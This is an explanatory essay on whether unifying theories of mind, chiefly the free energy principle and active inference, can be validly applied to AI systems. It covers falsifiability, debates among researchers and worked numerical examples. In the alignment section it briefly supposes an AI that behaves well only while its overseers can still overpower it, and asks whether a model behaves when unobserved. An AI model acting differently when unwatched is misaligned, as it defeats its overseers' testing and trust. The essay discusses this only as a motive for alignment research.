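# Judging grand unifying theories of mind when they are applied to AI systems

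## What unifying theories of mind claim, and how they reach AI research

A unifying theory of mind is meant to explain many kinds of mind by one principle. Proponents now say that several such theories cover both brains and artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind today's AI systems. The best known is the free energy principle of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. According to this principle, anything from a synapse to a person keeps a single quantity low. Others concern consciousness or how networks represent the data they learn from. Most of these theories began in neuroscience, and researchers have since applied them to language models and other AI systems.

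### Why alignment researchers want one

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of it consists of testing existing systems, but the systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet, and nobody knows how they will be designed. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* illustrates the difficulty with a country that is thinking of making a man called Bob its dictator. The citizens could first make Bob mock-dictator of a town and watch for abuses. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of how he would behave if he commanded the army. An AI able to overpower its overseers would differ in the same way from the AI they tested, and they would need a theory of cognition to infer the behavior of one from the other. The essay also cautions that such a theory could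 fail under new conditions, just as Newtonian mechanics, despite its enormous record of successful predictions, would misdirect a payload sent to a distant planet at relativistic speed.

Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he told Filan that researchers would have a better chance of aligning AI if they had something like a "physics of intelligent systems" than if they relied on heuristics and experience.

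A second attraction is that neuroscientists already know a good deal about one kind of mind. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore without constant disaster and often cooperate. The paper sorts proposals for borrowing from the brain by David Marr's levels of analysis: the task the brain solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that runs them. It recommends working on all the levels together, partly because it is so hard to forecast which properties of the brain matter for safety. A true unifying theory would help with that forecast, since whatever belongs to the shared principle should carry over to artificial networks. The result would not necessarily be safe. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge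 that humans also wage war and fall for manipulation, and would copy only selected properties.

### The free energy principle from its parts

Suppose a person looks outside in the morning and sees wet ground. The wet ground is the observation, *o*. Whether it rained in the night is the hidden cause, *s*, which the person has to infer. Inference needs a generative model, which Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, define as a joint probability distribution over causes and observations, p(s,o). It combines a prior p(s), the probability of each cause before the person looks, with a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of the observation given each cause.

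Together these determine the overall probability of the observation, p(o). Surprise is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln p(o), so improbable observations have high surprise. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of an elephant in an office. An observation can have high surprise under a model without anyone feeling surprised.

Bayes' rule gives the correct belief after the observation, the posterior p(s|o), as p(s,o) divided by p(o). With one yes-or-no cause that takes a line of arithmetic. With 300 such causes, p(o) is a sum over 2^300 combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Variational free energy is a way round the sum. The system takes some approximate belief q(s), which may be quite wrong, and evaluates

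F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s,o)] = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

E_q means the average weighted by the belief q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another; it is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. The first expression contains only the belief and the model, so a system can use it without knowing p(o). The second follows from the first because p(s,o) = p(s|o) p(o). It shows that free energy equals surprise plus the error in the belief, measured as the KL divergence of q from the posterior p(s|o). Free energy can therefore never fall below surprise, which is why *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) calls it a bound from above. Adjusting q until F stops falling brings q as close to the posterior as the permitted forms of belief allow.

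Suppose that in the window example the prior probability of rain is 0.2, and the ground is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.3 if it did not (someone runs a sprinkler). Then p(o) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and surprise is −ln 0.42 = 0.868. The posterior probability of rain is 0.18/0.42 = 0.429. If the person sees the wet ground but keeps their belief in rain at 0.2, F is 0.984, which is 0.117 above surprise. Updating the belief to 0.429 removes this gap, so F equals surprise.

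Free energy can also be split into complexity and accuracy, which *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* (Lyons and Gottfried, 2026) describes as a trade-off. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation, and it appears in the table with its sign reversed, as misfit.

| Belief in rain | Complexity | Misfit | Free energy F | Excess over surprise |
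|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no update) | 0 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.117 |
| 0.429 (posterior) | 0.134 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0 |
| 0.9 (overreaction) | 1.146 | 0.215 | 1.361 | 0.493 |

A person who jumps to a 0.9 probability of rain explains the wet ground best but has the highest free energy, because the prior made rain unlikely and a sprinkler could also have wet the ground.

Surprise is 0.868 in every row. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) disputes the common statement that minimising free energy also minimises surprise, because in general it lowers only an upper bound on surprise and leaves surprise unchanged. To change surprise, the person must change the model or the observation. Dry ground has a surprise of only 0.545 under the same model, so a person who mopped the ground dry would lower surprise by acting.

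So far this is statistics, and machine learning uses the same quantity with its sign reversed, under the name "evidence lower bound". Friston applied it to physical systems in general. His free energy principle is the claim that systems which keep themselves distinct from their surroundings behave as if they minimise variational free energy. The description treats a system's internal states, such as neural activity and synaptic strength, as encoding a belief about what lies outside. The system need not calculate F, just as a falling stone need not calculate its trajectory. Kearney (2026) notes in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* that Friston regards the principle as a mathematical construct for which falsification is not a clear goal.

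### Predictive processing and active inference

More specific theories, called process theories, are based on the principle. A process theory is a claim about which algorithm or mechanism a particular kind of system runs, and it can be false.

Predictive processing is a family of process theories on which the brain predicts its input and updates on the errors. Higher brain areas send predictions to lower ones, down to how active each light receptor should be, and only the errors travel up. An older view had most signals travelling the other way, with the eye sending a rich stream of data inward for successive brain areas to refine into more abstract descriptions. In predictive processing, the brain also weights each error by its precision, the inverse of its variance, so an error from a reliable signal changes beliefs more than one from a noisy signal. For example, wet ground seen through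 a steamed-up window should change the belief in rain less than wet ground seen clearly. The link to free energy is exact when all random fluctuations are Gaussian. Precision-weighted prediction errors are then the gradients of free energy, so reducing one reduces the other.

Active inference is a process theory that adds action. An agent acts to bring about the observations preferred or expected under its model. In Kulveit's example, from the interview with Filan, a person predicts holding a cup of tea but isn't holding one, which creates a prediction error. The person can remove the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup, and the theory treats both as solutions to one inference problem. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) relays the point that an active inference agent therefore assumes its goal was reached and infers which actions most probably led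 there, whereas an ordinary planner works out what to do to reach the goal.

An agent that only sought good predictions could sit in a featureless room or learn to predict its own starvation. Kulveit grants that the basic framework contains no drive towards anything useful, and that its developers supply one with "fixed priors". For example, evolution gives an animal a prediction of normal body temperature that no evidence can revise, so a cold animal has to find warmth. The theory also scores plans by expected free energy, which combines how far a plan's likely outcomes stray from the preferred ones with how much uncertainty its observations would leave. A plan can therefore score well because it would be informative, even if it brings no preferred outcome immediately.

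According to Kulveit, the theory that brains predict their sensory input is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, while the theory that the same equations also govern action is much more disputed.

### Theories of consciousness and of convergence

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from properties that its proponents take every experience to have, such as being unified and specific, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) turns each property into a requirement on physical cause and effect. These requirements lead to a procedure that should determine, for any patch of matter, whether it is conscious and what it is conscious of. As Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Integrated information theory*, the procedure measures how much information the state of the whole carries about its own past and future beyond what the parts carry.

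In global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel, and a workspace that holds only a few items at a time. According to *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, an item becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and long-range neurons make it available across the brain.

The convergence claim, that all capable networks arrive at one representation, comes from machine learning. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes increasingly agree on which data points are similar, and are heading for a shared statistical model of reality. The paper extends the idea to brains, arguing that brains and machines face the same problem of extracting the structure in images, text and sounds.

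None of these claims is settled. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines the convergence. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) jointly tested the consciousness theories in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, and according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the results undermined the central predictions of both.

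The theories also differ in how they apply to AI systems. IIT covers all matter, so it applies to any computer chip. GNWT requires a particular organisation, a workspace, which a given network may lack. The convergence claim is about networks that have become capable through training, so it implies little about small or badly trained ones.

### Three uses in AI research

Some researchers use a unifying theory to explain a network that already exists. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, describe large language models as unusual active inference agents. The model's sensory input is text, and its output acts on the world whenever a person posts it or follows its advice. They found that the model lacks a tight loop from its actions back to its perception of their effects. They expected that closing the loop might produce a drive to reduce prediction error by changing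 the world, which alignment researchers would want to know in advance. On a smaller scale, Friston and Parr point to work that interprets attention heads, the components a language model uses to select relevant earlier text, as estimates of precision. An explanation of this kind should include a new fact about the network that readers can check.

Other researchers use a theory to design a new network. Predictive coding, the version of predictive processing in which separate signals carry predictions and errors, has inspired training methods that might replace backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. Friston and Parr concede that it "has yet to be established at scale". *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a small language model whose modules can communicate only through a workspace, then examines whether the trained model uses that workspace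 as global workspace theory requires.

In He and Wu's test, one module tracks who holds each object, another tracks where each person is, and the question is "Where is the football?" Jeff holds it and is in the room, so the answer is "room". The second module could produce that answer by receiving Jeff's name and looking up his location, which is the computation the theory describes, or by receiving a finished answer and passing it on. To distinguish these, He and Wu swapped in a message from a different scenario, in which Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. In the original scenario, Bill is in the hospital. A module that ignores the message should still answer "room", one that only forwards it should answer "kitchen", and one that combines it with its own information should answer "hospital". Their main models gave the combined answer in 97% of cases. But of two other workspace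 models that differed only in training data, one combined and one forwarded, so building the theory's architecture into a network evidently does not guarantee the theory's computation. A successful design would not confirm the theory as an account of brains either, because an idea that is false of brains can still be useful in engineering.

Researchers also use these theories to decide whether an AI system has goals or experience. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) arrange theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as decisive, from outward behaviour down to a living body's interactions with its environment. They then combine a person's confidence in each level with evidence about the system. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending as much on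 the choice of theory as on how the evidence is read. Chandaria and colleagues present this range to show how sensitive the result is to assumptions, and warn against treating it as an empirical estimate.

Goals raise a related difficulty. In active inference, a preference is a prior over outcomes, and Friston and Parr acknowledge that this involves a circularity. We can explain an agent's behaviour by what it finds rewarding, or define its reward as whatever outcome its most plausible behaviour would achieve. If an observer infers the goal from the behaviour in the second way, calling the system goal-directed adds nothing to the record of what it did.

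### Falsifiability and usefulness

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. The rain model is falsifiable because it implies wet ground on about 42 mornings in 100, so a run of 90 wet mornings would refute it. The formula for F is not falsifiable, because it follows from the definitions of its terms and holds whatever the weather does. Falsifiability also comes in degrees, since some claims exclude many outcomes and others hardly any. Lyons and Gottfried describe how psychologists have often worked with verbal theories so loose that conflicting results could all count as agreement. They recommend mathematical models because these require theorists to commit to particular relations. But a mathematical model with enough free choices can fit conflicting results as easily as a vague verbal theory can.

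A theory's predictive content, meaning what it excludes, is a separate question from its usefulness. The evidence lower bound excludes nothing about the world, yet engineers train networks with it every day. Lyons and Gottfried use active inference to model how wine tasters swirl, sniff and revise their guesses, and the model can be useful to them even though they explicitly do not claim that tasters' brains perform the computations. Conversely, a theory might correctly predict some statistical property of a language model's internal activity and survive every attempt to refute it, yet not help an alignment researcher tell whether the model will behave when nobody is checking.

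## Deciding what kind of claim is being made

A paper on the free energy principle (FEP) may contain a theorem, a hypothesis about neurons and a curve fitted to one volunteer's eye movements, all described in the same vocabulary. Anyone judging whether the theory is right about an AI system has to separate these first, because a result that disproves the hypothesis would not disprove the theorem.

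In this debate, a principle is a mathematical statement that holds for every system meeting its assumptions. Mathematicians can check the proof, and users can check whether the assumptions hold, but no experiment tests the principle itself. A process theory does need experiments, because it is a claim about mechanism. A fitted model is a process theory with every open choice made and its parameters set to match one body of data. Its test is how well it predicts data not used to fit it.

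The wet-ground example can show all three kinds of claim. The claim that free energy F never falls below surprise is a principle. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people who see wet ground start from their prior belief in rain, 0.2, and move downhill on F in small steps. That is a process theory. If steps of one tenth of the slope best match one volunteer's answers, fixing that number gives a fitted model, in which the volunteer's belief goes from 0.2 to 0.31, 0.36 and 0.39 on its way to 0.43. Somebody who applied Bayes' rule would go from 0.2 to 0.43 at once, so the psychologist could compare the two accounts by interrupting people and asking what they believe. The process theory would be false if people jumped. If they moved in steps, but the volunteer took larger ones the next day, only the fitted model would fail. Neither result would contradict the principle, because F would still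 not have fallen below surprise.

A claim's name is a poor guide to what kind of claim it is. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which Friston wrote with other proponents, acknowledges that early publications presented the free energy principle as a theory, for example as a "unified brain theory", whereas it now counts as a formal structure with no empirical content of its own. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, complains that people use the name both for the bare mathematics and for the models they build with it. "Active inference" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either a general description of self-organising systems or a specific planning algorithm. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, looks for the link between the mathematics and the world. Unlike a principle, a theory states which mathematical quantities correspond to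 which observable things, so it can turn out to be wrong.

### The comparison with least action

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) treat the mathematics of the free energy principle as a general description, like Hamilton's principle of least action in physics, rather than a theory that an experiment could refute. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, they call the principle so simple that it is "(almost) tautological". Biologists often ask what things must do in order to exist. Friston and his colleagues instead assume that a thing exists, in the sense of staying distinct from its surroundings, and ask what it must then do. Their answer follows from the definition of a thing.

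The action of a thrown ball is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, a quantity called the Lagrangian, added up over the flight. Take a one-kilogram ball thrown straight up and caught two seconds later, with gravity at 10 metres per second squared and no air resistance. If the ball stayed in the hand, its action would be 0. A flight peaking at 8 metres would have an action of about −21.3 joule-seconds, and one peaking at 5 metres about −33.3. The flight to 5 metres has the lowest action of any path, and it is the one a real ball would follow.

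The principle alone would not have given this number, because the calculation also needed the mass, the strength of gravity and the formula "kinetic minus potential". Friston and colleagues make the same point when they say that no one can learn from least action how to throw a ball, but that it gives everything needed to simulate a particular throw. In the FEP, the generative model supplies the details, and they accept that choosing a specific model amounts to committing to a falsifiable theory.

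In *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) agree that the free energy principle (FEP) is unfalsifiable but think the comparison with the principle of least action is flawed. Mathematically, minimising an action yields certain equations of motion. Physicists also claim that real bodies obey such equations, and this could have been false. Not every possible motion comes from an action, and physicists have so far mostly been unable to describe systems that lose energy through friction this way. If most of nature had been like that, least action would have been a mathematical curiosity. The FEP in its general form includes no comparable claim that could have been false, because it takes a system's behaviour as given and interprets it as inference.

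Some writers prefer to compare the free energy principle (FEP) with Noether's theorem, which proves that symmetries of a physical system come with conserved quantities. For example, if the laws governing a system do not change over time, its energy stays constant. The theorem does not establish which systems have such symmetries. Similarly, the FEP connects systems that have a certain statistical structure to a description in terms of inference, but does not establish which systems have that structure. Friston and colleagues concede in a footnote that Noether's theorem is perhaps the better analogy, and credit Millidge with the suggestion.

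The choice of analogy affects what a user can expect from the theory. A physicist can use least action and a Lagrangian to derive a motion nobody has yet observed. Millidge and colleagues say that the FEP does not naturally allow this kind of prediction, because a researcher has to know how a system behaves before writing down the free energy it minimises. They see more promise in design, where an engineer picks the states a system should settle into and derives dynamics that will take it there.

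### Guiding research without being testable

A theory that makes no predictions might still lead scientists to good experiments. In The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, four researchers discussed this, using the FEP as one example. Cian O'Donnell held that an unfalsifiable theory is useful if it helps somebody think of an experiment whose data improve our understanding of the brain. David Barack thought the FEP offers a set of concepts for organising evidence, as dynamical systems theory does, and found that acceptable as long as some part of the package makes testable predictions.

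Stephanie Palmer wanted researchers to work out what the principle implies for a given brain area and then compare that with what other frameworks imply. When her own group found that cells in the retina carry almost as much information about the near future as is theoretically possible, the reviewers were scathing. The result won acceptance more easily after the group showed that a standard textbook model of the same cells fell short of the limit. She had the impression that FEP researchers had done less of this kind of work.

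To say that the free energy principle (FEP) guides research is to make a claim about researchers, which can be checked. A defender should be able to name experiments that the FEP led to and that an older idea would probably not have suggested. The moderator, Grace Lindsay, asked a harder question: how could anyone tell in advance which of two untestable theories will inspire better experiments? Palmer suggested comparing how much they explain, and the others did not settle the question.

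### Taking the mathematics for the mechanism

Scientists often use equations from one field in another. Andrews separates a model's structure, which is its equations, from its construal, which is what a scientist takes those equations to stand for. In 1910 Alfred Lotka published equations for chemical reactions that speed themselves up. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish had multiplied in the Adriatic when the First World War stopped most of the fishing. The two models had the same structure but different construals, and nobody took the shared equations to mean that fish and chemicals are the same kind of thing.

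The temptation is stronger with the FEP. When Richard Feynman minimised a free energy to approximate the energetics of physical systems, the term did refer to energy. Statisticians later borrowed the method to approximate probabilities, and "free energy" became a purely statistical quantity. Andrews warns against reification, which is treating part of a model as part of the world, and concludes that asking whether the FEP is true is a category mistake, because only a model that combines its equations with a construal can be true or false. This is an objection to both critics who demand predictions from the FEP and enthusiasts who regard it as a discovery about brains.

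A more specific dispute concerns how the FEP defines a thing's boundary. It uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of its outside. A hydrologist predicting the water level at the last gauge on a river may find that, once the reading at the gauge just upstream is known, the other gauges add no information. The upstream gauge is then a Markov blanket for the last one, but it would be odd to infer from this that the last gauge is an agent.

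Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, call blankets of this useful, modest kind Pearl blankets, after Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept in work on probabilistic reasoning. A Friston blanket, by contrast, is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. They accuse the literature of conflating the two. Pearl blankets have empirical support but settle few philosophical questions. Friston blankets could settle many, but they require strong theoretical assumptions. Baltieri (2021), a co-author, explains in a summary of the same title that conclusions about what exists need extra metaphysical premises. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but see a continuum between the two readings, because modelling choices and constraints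 can be part of an explanation.

The philosophers Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright question whether the free energy principle can serve as a first principle for biology. As they reconstruct it, the argument for the principle moves from physics to biology through a definition. Free-energy theorists define adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps average surprise low, so it follows that adaptive organisms keep surprise low. But biologists may not mean the same thing by "adaptive". Colombo and Wright borrow an awkward case from Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, in which a wolf comes upon a sudden glut of deer and would do well to eat more than it is used to.

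Colombo and Wright also point out that many biologists explain a capacity by finding the parts that produce it, and the FEP doesn't specify any. A defender can add predictive coding as the mechanism, but then the explanation comes from predictive coding. Predictive coding is also only one of several algorithms that could minimise free energy, and a bacterium has no layers of neurons to run it on. Colombo and Wright would still like free-energy theorists to continue their first-principles approach alongside the study of mechanisms.

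Even an exact mathematical match need not reveal a mechanism. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) cautions that surprise can equal minimised free energy without the physical system performing any Bayesian inference. For example, suppose a printed card reads "wet ground: 43% chance of rain; dry ground: 3%". Apart from rounding, these are the correct posteriors under the rain model, so the card's probabilities minimise free energy for either observation, even though the inference was done by whoever worked out the numbers.

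### The reply: a map of things that behave like maps

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that critics who accuse the free energy principle (FEP) of confusing a map with its territory have misunderstood what it is a map of. The scientist has a model of the whole system, which includes both a thing and its surroundings. The thing's internal states track what lies outside it, so they can count as a model too. The FEP is therefore meant to describe the parts of the world that themselves act like maps. It describes them only "as if" they perform inference, so they need not literally do so.

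This answers the charge that the mathematics itself rests on a confusion, but it leaves "model" with a very weak meaning. On their account, anything coupled to something else holds a model of it, in a sense they call "very trivial", and the environment models the organism just as the organism models the environment. Accepting that a chatbot models its users in this sense doesn't tell a reader whether it represents their wishes or plans around them.

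Their other argument is that the FEP is equivalent to the principle of maximum entropy, which is to pick the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what we know. They infer that an FEP model is the optimal model of a system given our knowledge of it. Such a model can still be wrong about the system, because our knowledge may be incomplete. Suppose all we know about a die is that its rolls average 3.5. Maximum entropy gives every face a probability of 1/6. But a trick die that lands only on 3 or 4, equally often, has the same average and never lands on 6.

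Ramstead and colleagues grant that the specific model does most of the "heavy lifting". They write that trying to falsify the free energy principle (FEP) would be like trying to falsify calculus, and that when a prediction fails, the mistake usually lies in the application. That attitude is reasonable for calculus, but it implies that successful predictions, like failed ones, are evidence about the application rather than the FEP.

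Even sympathetic philosophers disagree with Friston about what it means to say that neurons act "as if" they perform inference. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston maintains that describing neurons as performing inference can be exact at a suitable scale, just as an astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere when calculating its motion, though someone landing on it needs to know about the craters. In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff replies that the free energy principle holds in an idealised model, as Galileo's law of equal heights does, and that this does not count against it.

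Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff defend the view that some FEP models describe real features of brains. They accuse their opponents of a "literalist fallacy", which is concluding that the models are merely useful fictions because organisms do not exactly embody the equations. A model can be partly true, and they take the success of active inference models of eye movements as prima facie evidence that some are. This at least shifts the argument to particular models, which evidence can support or undermine. Evidence about artificial networks can be unusually direct, because a researcher can replace an internal message and see whether the answer changes, as He and Wu did with their workspace models.

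### Whether a tautology is worth having

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that people are entitled never to think about the principle if it follows from its premises. In that case, anything they can derive from the principle they can also derive directly from those premises. He allows one kind of exception, which he illustrates with Noether's theorem.

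A molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum. A physicist can deduce this from Noether's theorem, because space has no preferred direction. Byrnes observes that a proof from first principles would be very nearly the same as the proof of the theorem itself, so a physicist who tries to avoid the theorem ends up largely re-proving it. The fact that 111,111,111 squared is 12,345,678,987,654,321 is equally certain, but physicists can do without it.

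Byrnes considers the free energy principle (FEP) trivially true. He says every concrete claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without it. He believes the cortex predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors, but that idea long predates the FEP and, unlike the FEP, could be false. He also doubts that a principle that covers both bacteria and people is a good starting point for understanding human curiosity, and he thinks engineers understand a thermostat better as an ordinary feedback controller than through the FEP.

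Roman Leventov, who worked with Kulveit on *Predictive Minds*, disagrees in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He values the FEP for its generality. Nobody knows whether the first AI with general intelligence will be a reinforcement learner, a transformer, a swarm or something else, so safety researchers need to discuss agents in terms that don't depend on the answer. He thinks active inference also clears up long-standing puzzles about agency, for instance by treating goals as beliefs about the future. He also thinks calling a lizard a reinforcement learner is no more natural than calling it an active inference agent, since scientists have to find out which algorithm better predicts its behaviour.

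The point about unknown designs is a good one for alignment research. But to meet Byrnes's standard, the FEP would have to make some result about agents easier to reach, as Noether's theorem does with the molecule, and not just provide a common vocabulary. Redescribing goals as beliefs does not yet do that. Leventov could fairly answer that a good vocabulary often comes before the results.

Millidge offers a way to compare principles that no experiment can refute. He invents a rival to least action, the Principle of Prime Action, under which bodies always move so that their action is a prime number. The ball caught after two seconds had an action of −33.3. Adding a constant to the Lagrangian doesn't change which flight has the least action, and a constant of 18.17 brings the total to 3, which is prime. If the ball is thrown so that it comes back after one second, its ordinary action is −4.17,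 and the same constant brings the total to 14, which is not prime. A believer in Prime Action has to find a new constant for this throw, and probably another for the next.

No observation will refute this person. Yet "kinetic minus potential" works for every throw without adjustment, so least action is clearly the better principle. (Millidge treats least action as unfalsifiable here, although in the paper with Seth and Buckley he counted it as falsifiable. Whether it is falsifiable depends on how contrived a Lagrangian one accepts.) Millidge proposes to make the comparison precise with the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that can be specified by shorter computer programs. Nobody can calculate that prior exactly, and Millidge admits that he has not done the mathematics for Prime Action, but judging by the ball example, the prior would probably favor least action.

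The free energy principle (FEP) is harder to place. Each application needs its own generative model, and Millidge and colleagues call such choices "ultimately arbitrary". If researchers have to choose new preferences for every animal or network to fit whatever it did, they are like the person hunting for a new constant. If a generative model from one situation carries over to others, they are closer to the physicist with a Lagrangian. Millidge also asks what a principle has led people to discover. The principle of least action has been fruitful for centuries. He thinks it is too early to tell for the FEP, but he would call it a significant win if brains turned out to run something like active inference.

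### Credit in the wrong place

Such a win would show that the FEP had suggested a good idea, but it would add nothing to the proof. People easily confuse the two, and Leventov comes close to doing so when he cites an experiment against Byrnes. In the 2022 DishBrain study, researchers connected living neurons in a dish to a simulation of the video game *Pong*. The neurons received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. Within five minutes, they showed apparent learning that did not appear in the control conditions. Leventov finds this hard to explain without the FEP and active inference.

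If the experiment had failed, the researchers would have concluded that such cultures do not learn to avoid unpredictable input, at least under these conditions. Nobody would have given up the FEP. So the success is evidence for the claim about neurons, and the strength of that evidence depends on what other accounts of learning would have predicted.

For anyone who has checked the proof, a theorem T has probability 1, and no experimental result E can change that, so P(T|E) = P(T) = 1. Conditioning on T also leaves the probability of a process theory H unchanged, so P(H|T) = P(H). Millidge and colleagues likewise say that process theories inspired by the FEP neither require nor support its validity. But real people do not see every consequence of what they accept, so a theorem can draw their attention to an H they had overlooked. If several hypotheses suggested this way have survived testing,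 that is a reason to test the next one.

Gershman is concerned with which assumptions in the process theory explain a model's success. A typical active inference model assumes that the brain represents probabilities, approximates them in a particular way and treats preferences as predictions. If the model fits the data, any one of these assumptions may be the reason. To find out which, researchers have to drop one at a time and see when the fit gets worse.

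People also make the opposite mistake and treat a hypothesis as if it were as certain as a theorem. Someone might argue that everything that persists minimises free energy, that an AI agent persists, and that it will therefore act to make its own predictions come true. The first premise holds only for systems that meet the free energy principle's mathematical conditions, and even then at most in the sense that they behave as if they minimise free energy. The conclusion is about the agent's plans, which in active inference also depend on preferences that the principle does not specify.

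Leventov himself complains that much of the literature "papers over" the transition from the FEP to active inference, and he quotes a 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues in which the crucial sentence begins with "Intuitively". He finds it "(somewhat) coherent" to treat active inference as inspired by the FEP but not derived from it, with beliefs about the future as an added assumption. He is not sure, because he thinks DishBrain may be evidence that the transition is real in nervous tissue.

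Byrnes has a quick test for claims that the FEP implies some behavior in organisms. The test is to imagine the simplest possible thing that holds itself together and keeps its internal conditions steady. If that thing does not show the behavior, the FEP does not imply the behavior. For example, a simulated cell that only swims away from heat may keep itself going quite well without curiosity, so the claim that organisms are curious needs some further assumption.

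A derivation that states its extra assumptions avoids this problem. Friston says that predictive coding follows from the free energy principle's equations under three approximations: treating groups of unknowns as independent, letting fast variables settle before slow ones change, and representing beliefs as bell curves. If recordings from some brain area contradicted predictive coding, a researcher would know which assumptions to suspect.

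### A form for sorting a claim

The form below applies to one sentence at a time. The right-hand column fills it in for an invented claim about a coding agent, an AI system that edits software. An entry of "process theory" does not mean that a decisive test exists yet. Kearney reports that some researchers doubt whether active inference's predictions differ enough from those of other theories to make it falsifiable. He considers it falsifiable and points to recent attempts to distinguish it from rivals.

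| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence about one named kind of system | "This agent reads the manual before editing because that plan has the lowest expected free energy." |
| What would refute it | A possible observation, or "nothing" | It reads the manual just as often when it already knows the contents. |
| Kind | Principle, process theory or fitted model | Process theory |
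| Literal or "as if" | Whether the system is supposed to carry out the calculation | Literal: the network should contain scores for alternative plans. |
| Choices made to fit the data | Preferences, priors and other settings | Preferred outcomes, inferred from the agent's past behaviour |
| Link to the principle | Derived, derived with listed assumptions, or inspired | Inspired |
| What a success would support | The narrowest claim that was at risk | This account of how the agent plans |
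| If nothing would refute it | A result that is easier to reach with it than without it | Not needed here; for the FEP itself, Byrnes knows of none about the brain. |

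## Checking that the theory's assumptions hold for the AI system

The free energy principle (FEP) can fail to apply to a system in the same way that a mathematical theorem can. No measurement could refute the theorem that the angles of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees. But a surveyor who relied on it for a triangle between the North Pole and two points on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other, would be out by 90 degrees, because that triangle isn't flat. Friston and colleagues allow for this when they say that the FEP may be falsifiable to the extent that its postulates refer to a specific class of real phenomena. Anyone applying it to an AI system should therefore check first that the system meets its conditions.

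### The conditions of the older formulation

From about 2012 to 2019, most work on the FEP used a formulation based on a system's states. It has three main conditions.

The system has to follow a Langevin equation, dx/dt = f(x) + ω, where ω is white Gaussian noise. Here x lists the states of the system and its surroundings, and f(x), called the flow, is how they would change without the noise. "Gaussian" means that the random disturbances follow a bell curve, and "white" means that the disturbance at one moment gives no information about the next. A standard example is a pollen grain jostled by water molecules.

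In a **steady state**, the probabilities of a system's states stay the same, although the states themselves change. A person's heart rate goes up and down all day, but its distribution may be much the same this month as last month. The FEP concerns steady states maintained by a continuous flow of energy, unlike the steady state of coffee that has cooled to room temperature. Animals age and die, so they can only approximately be in a steady state.

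A **Markov blanket** consists of sensory states, which the outside influences, and active states, which the inside influences. The inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket, and they must be statistically independent given its present values. The blanket need not be a physical surface. For example, the activity of the retina and the eye muscles could separate the visual cortex from an object in the room.

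These conditions are still in use. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an engineering account, lists both Langevin dynamics and a Markov blanket.

### Where the derivation breaks

According to the original derivation, the internal states of such a system will appear to perform Bayesian inference about the outside. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) divides the argument into six steps and finds that three of them do not follow.

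Free-energy theorists sometimes defined the blanket by which variables directly influence each other and sometimes by the statistical relationships between them, as if either definition guaranteed the other. Biehl and colleagues constructed a counterexample with four variables: outside, senses, actions and inside. The outside and inside never influence each other directly, but the published figures imply that they have a correlation of 0.15 when the senses and actions are held at their present values. This correlation arises because the blanket's earlier values influenced both sides and cannot be fully recovered from its present values.

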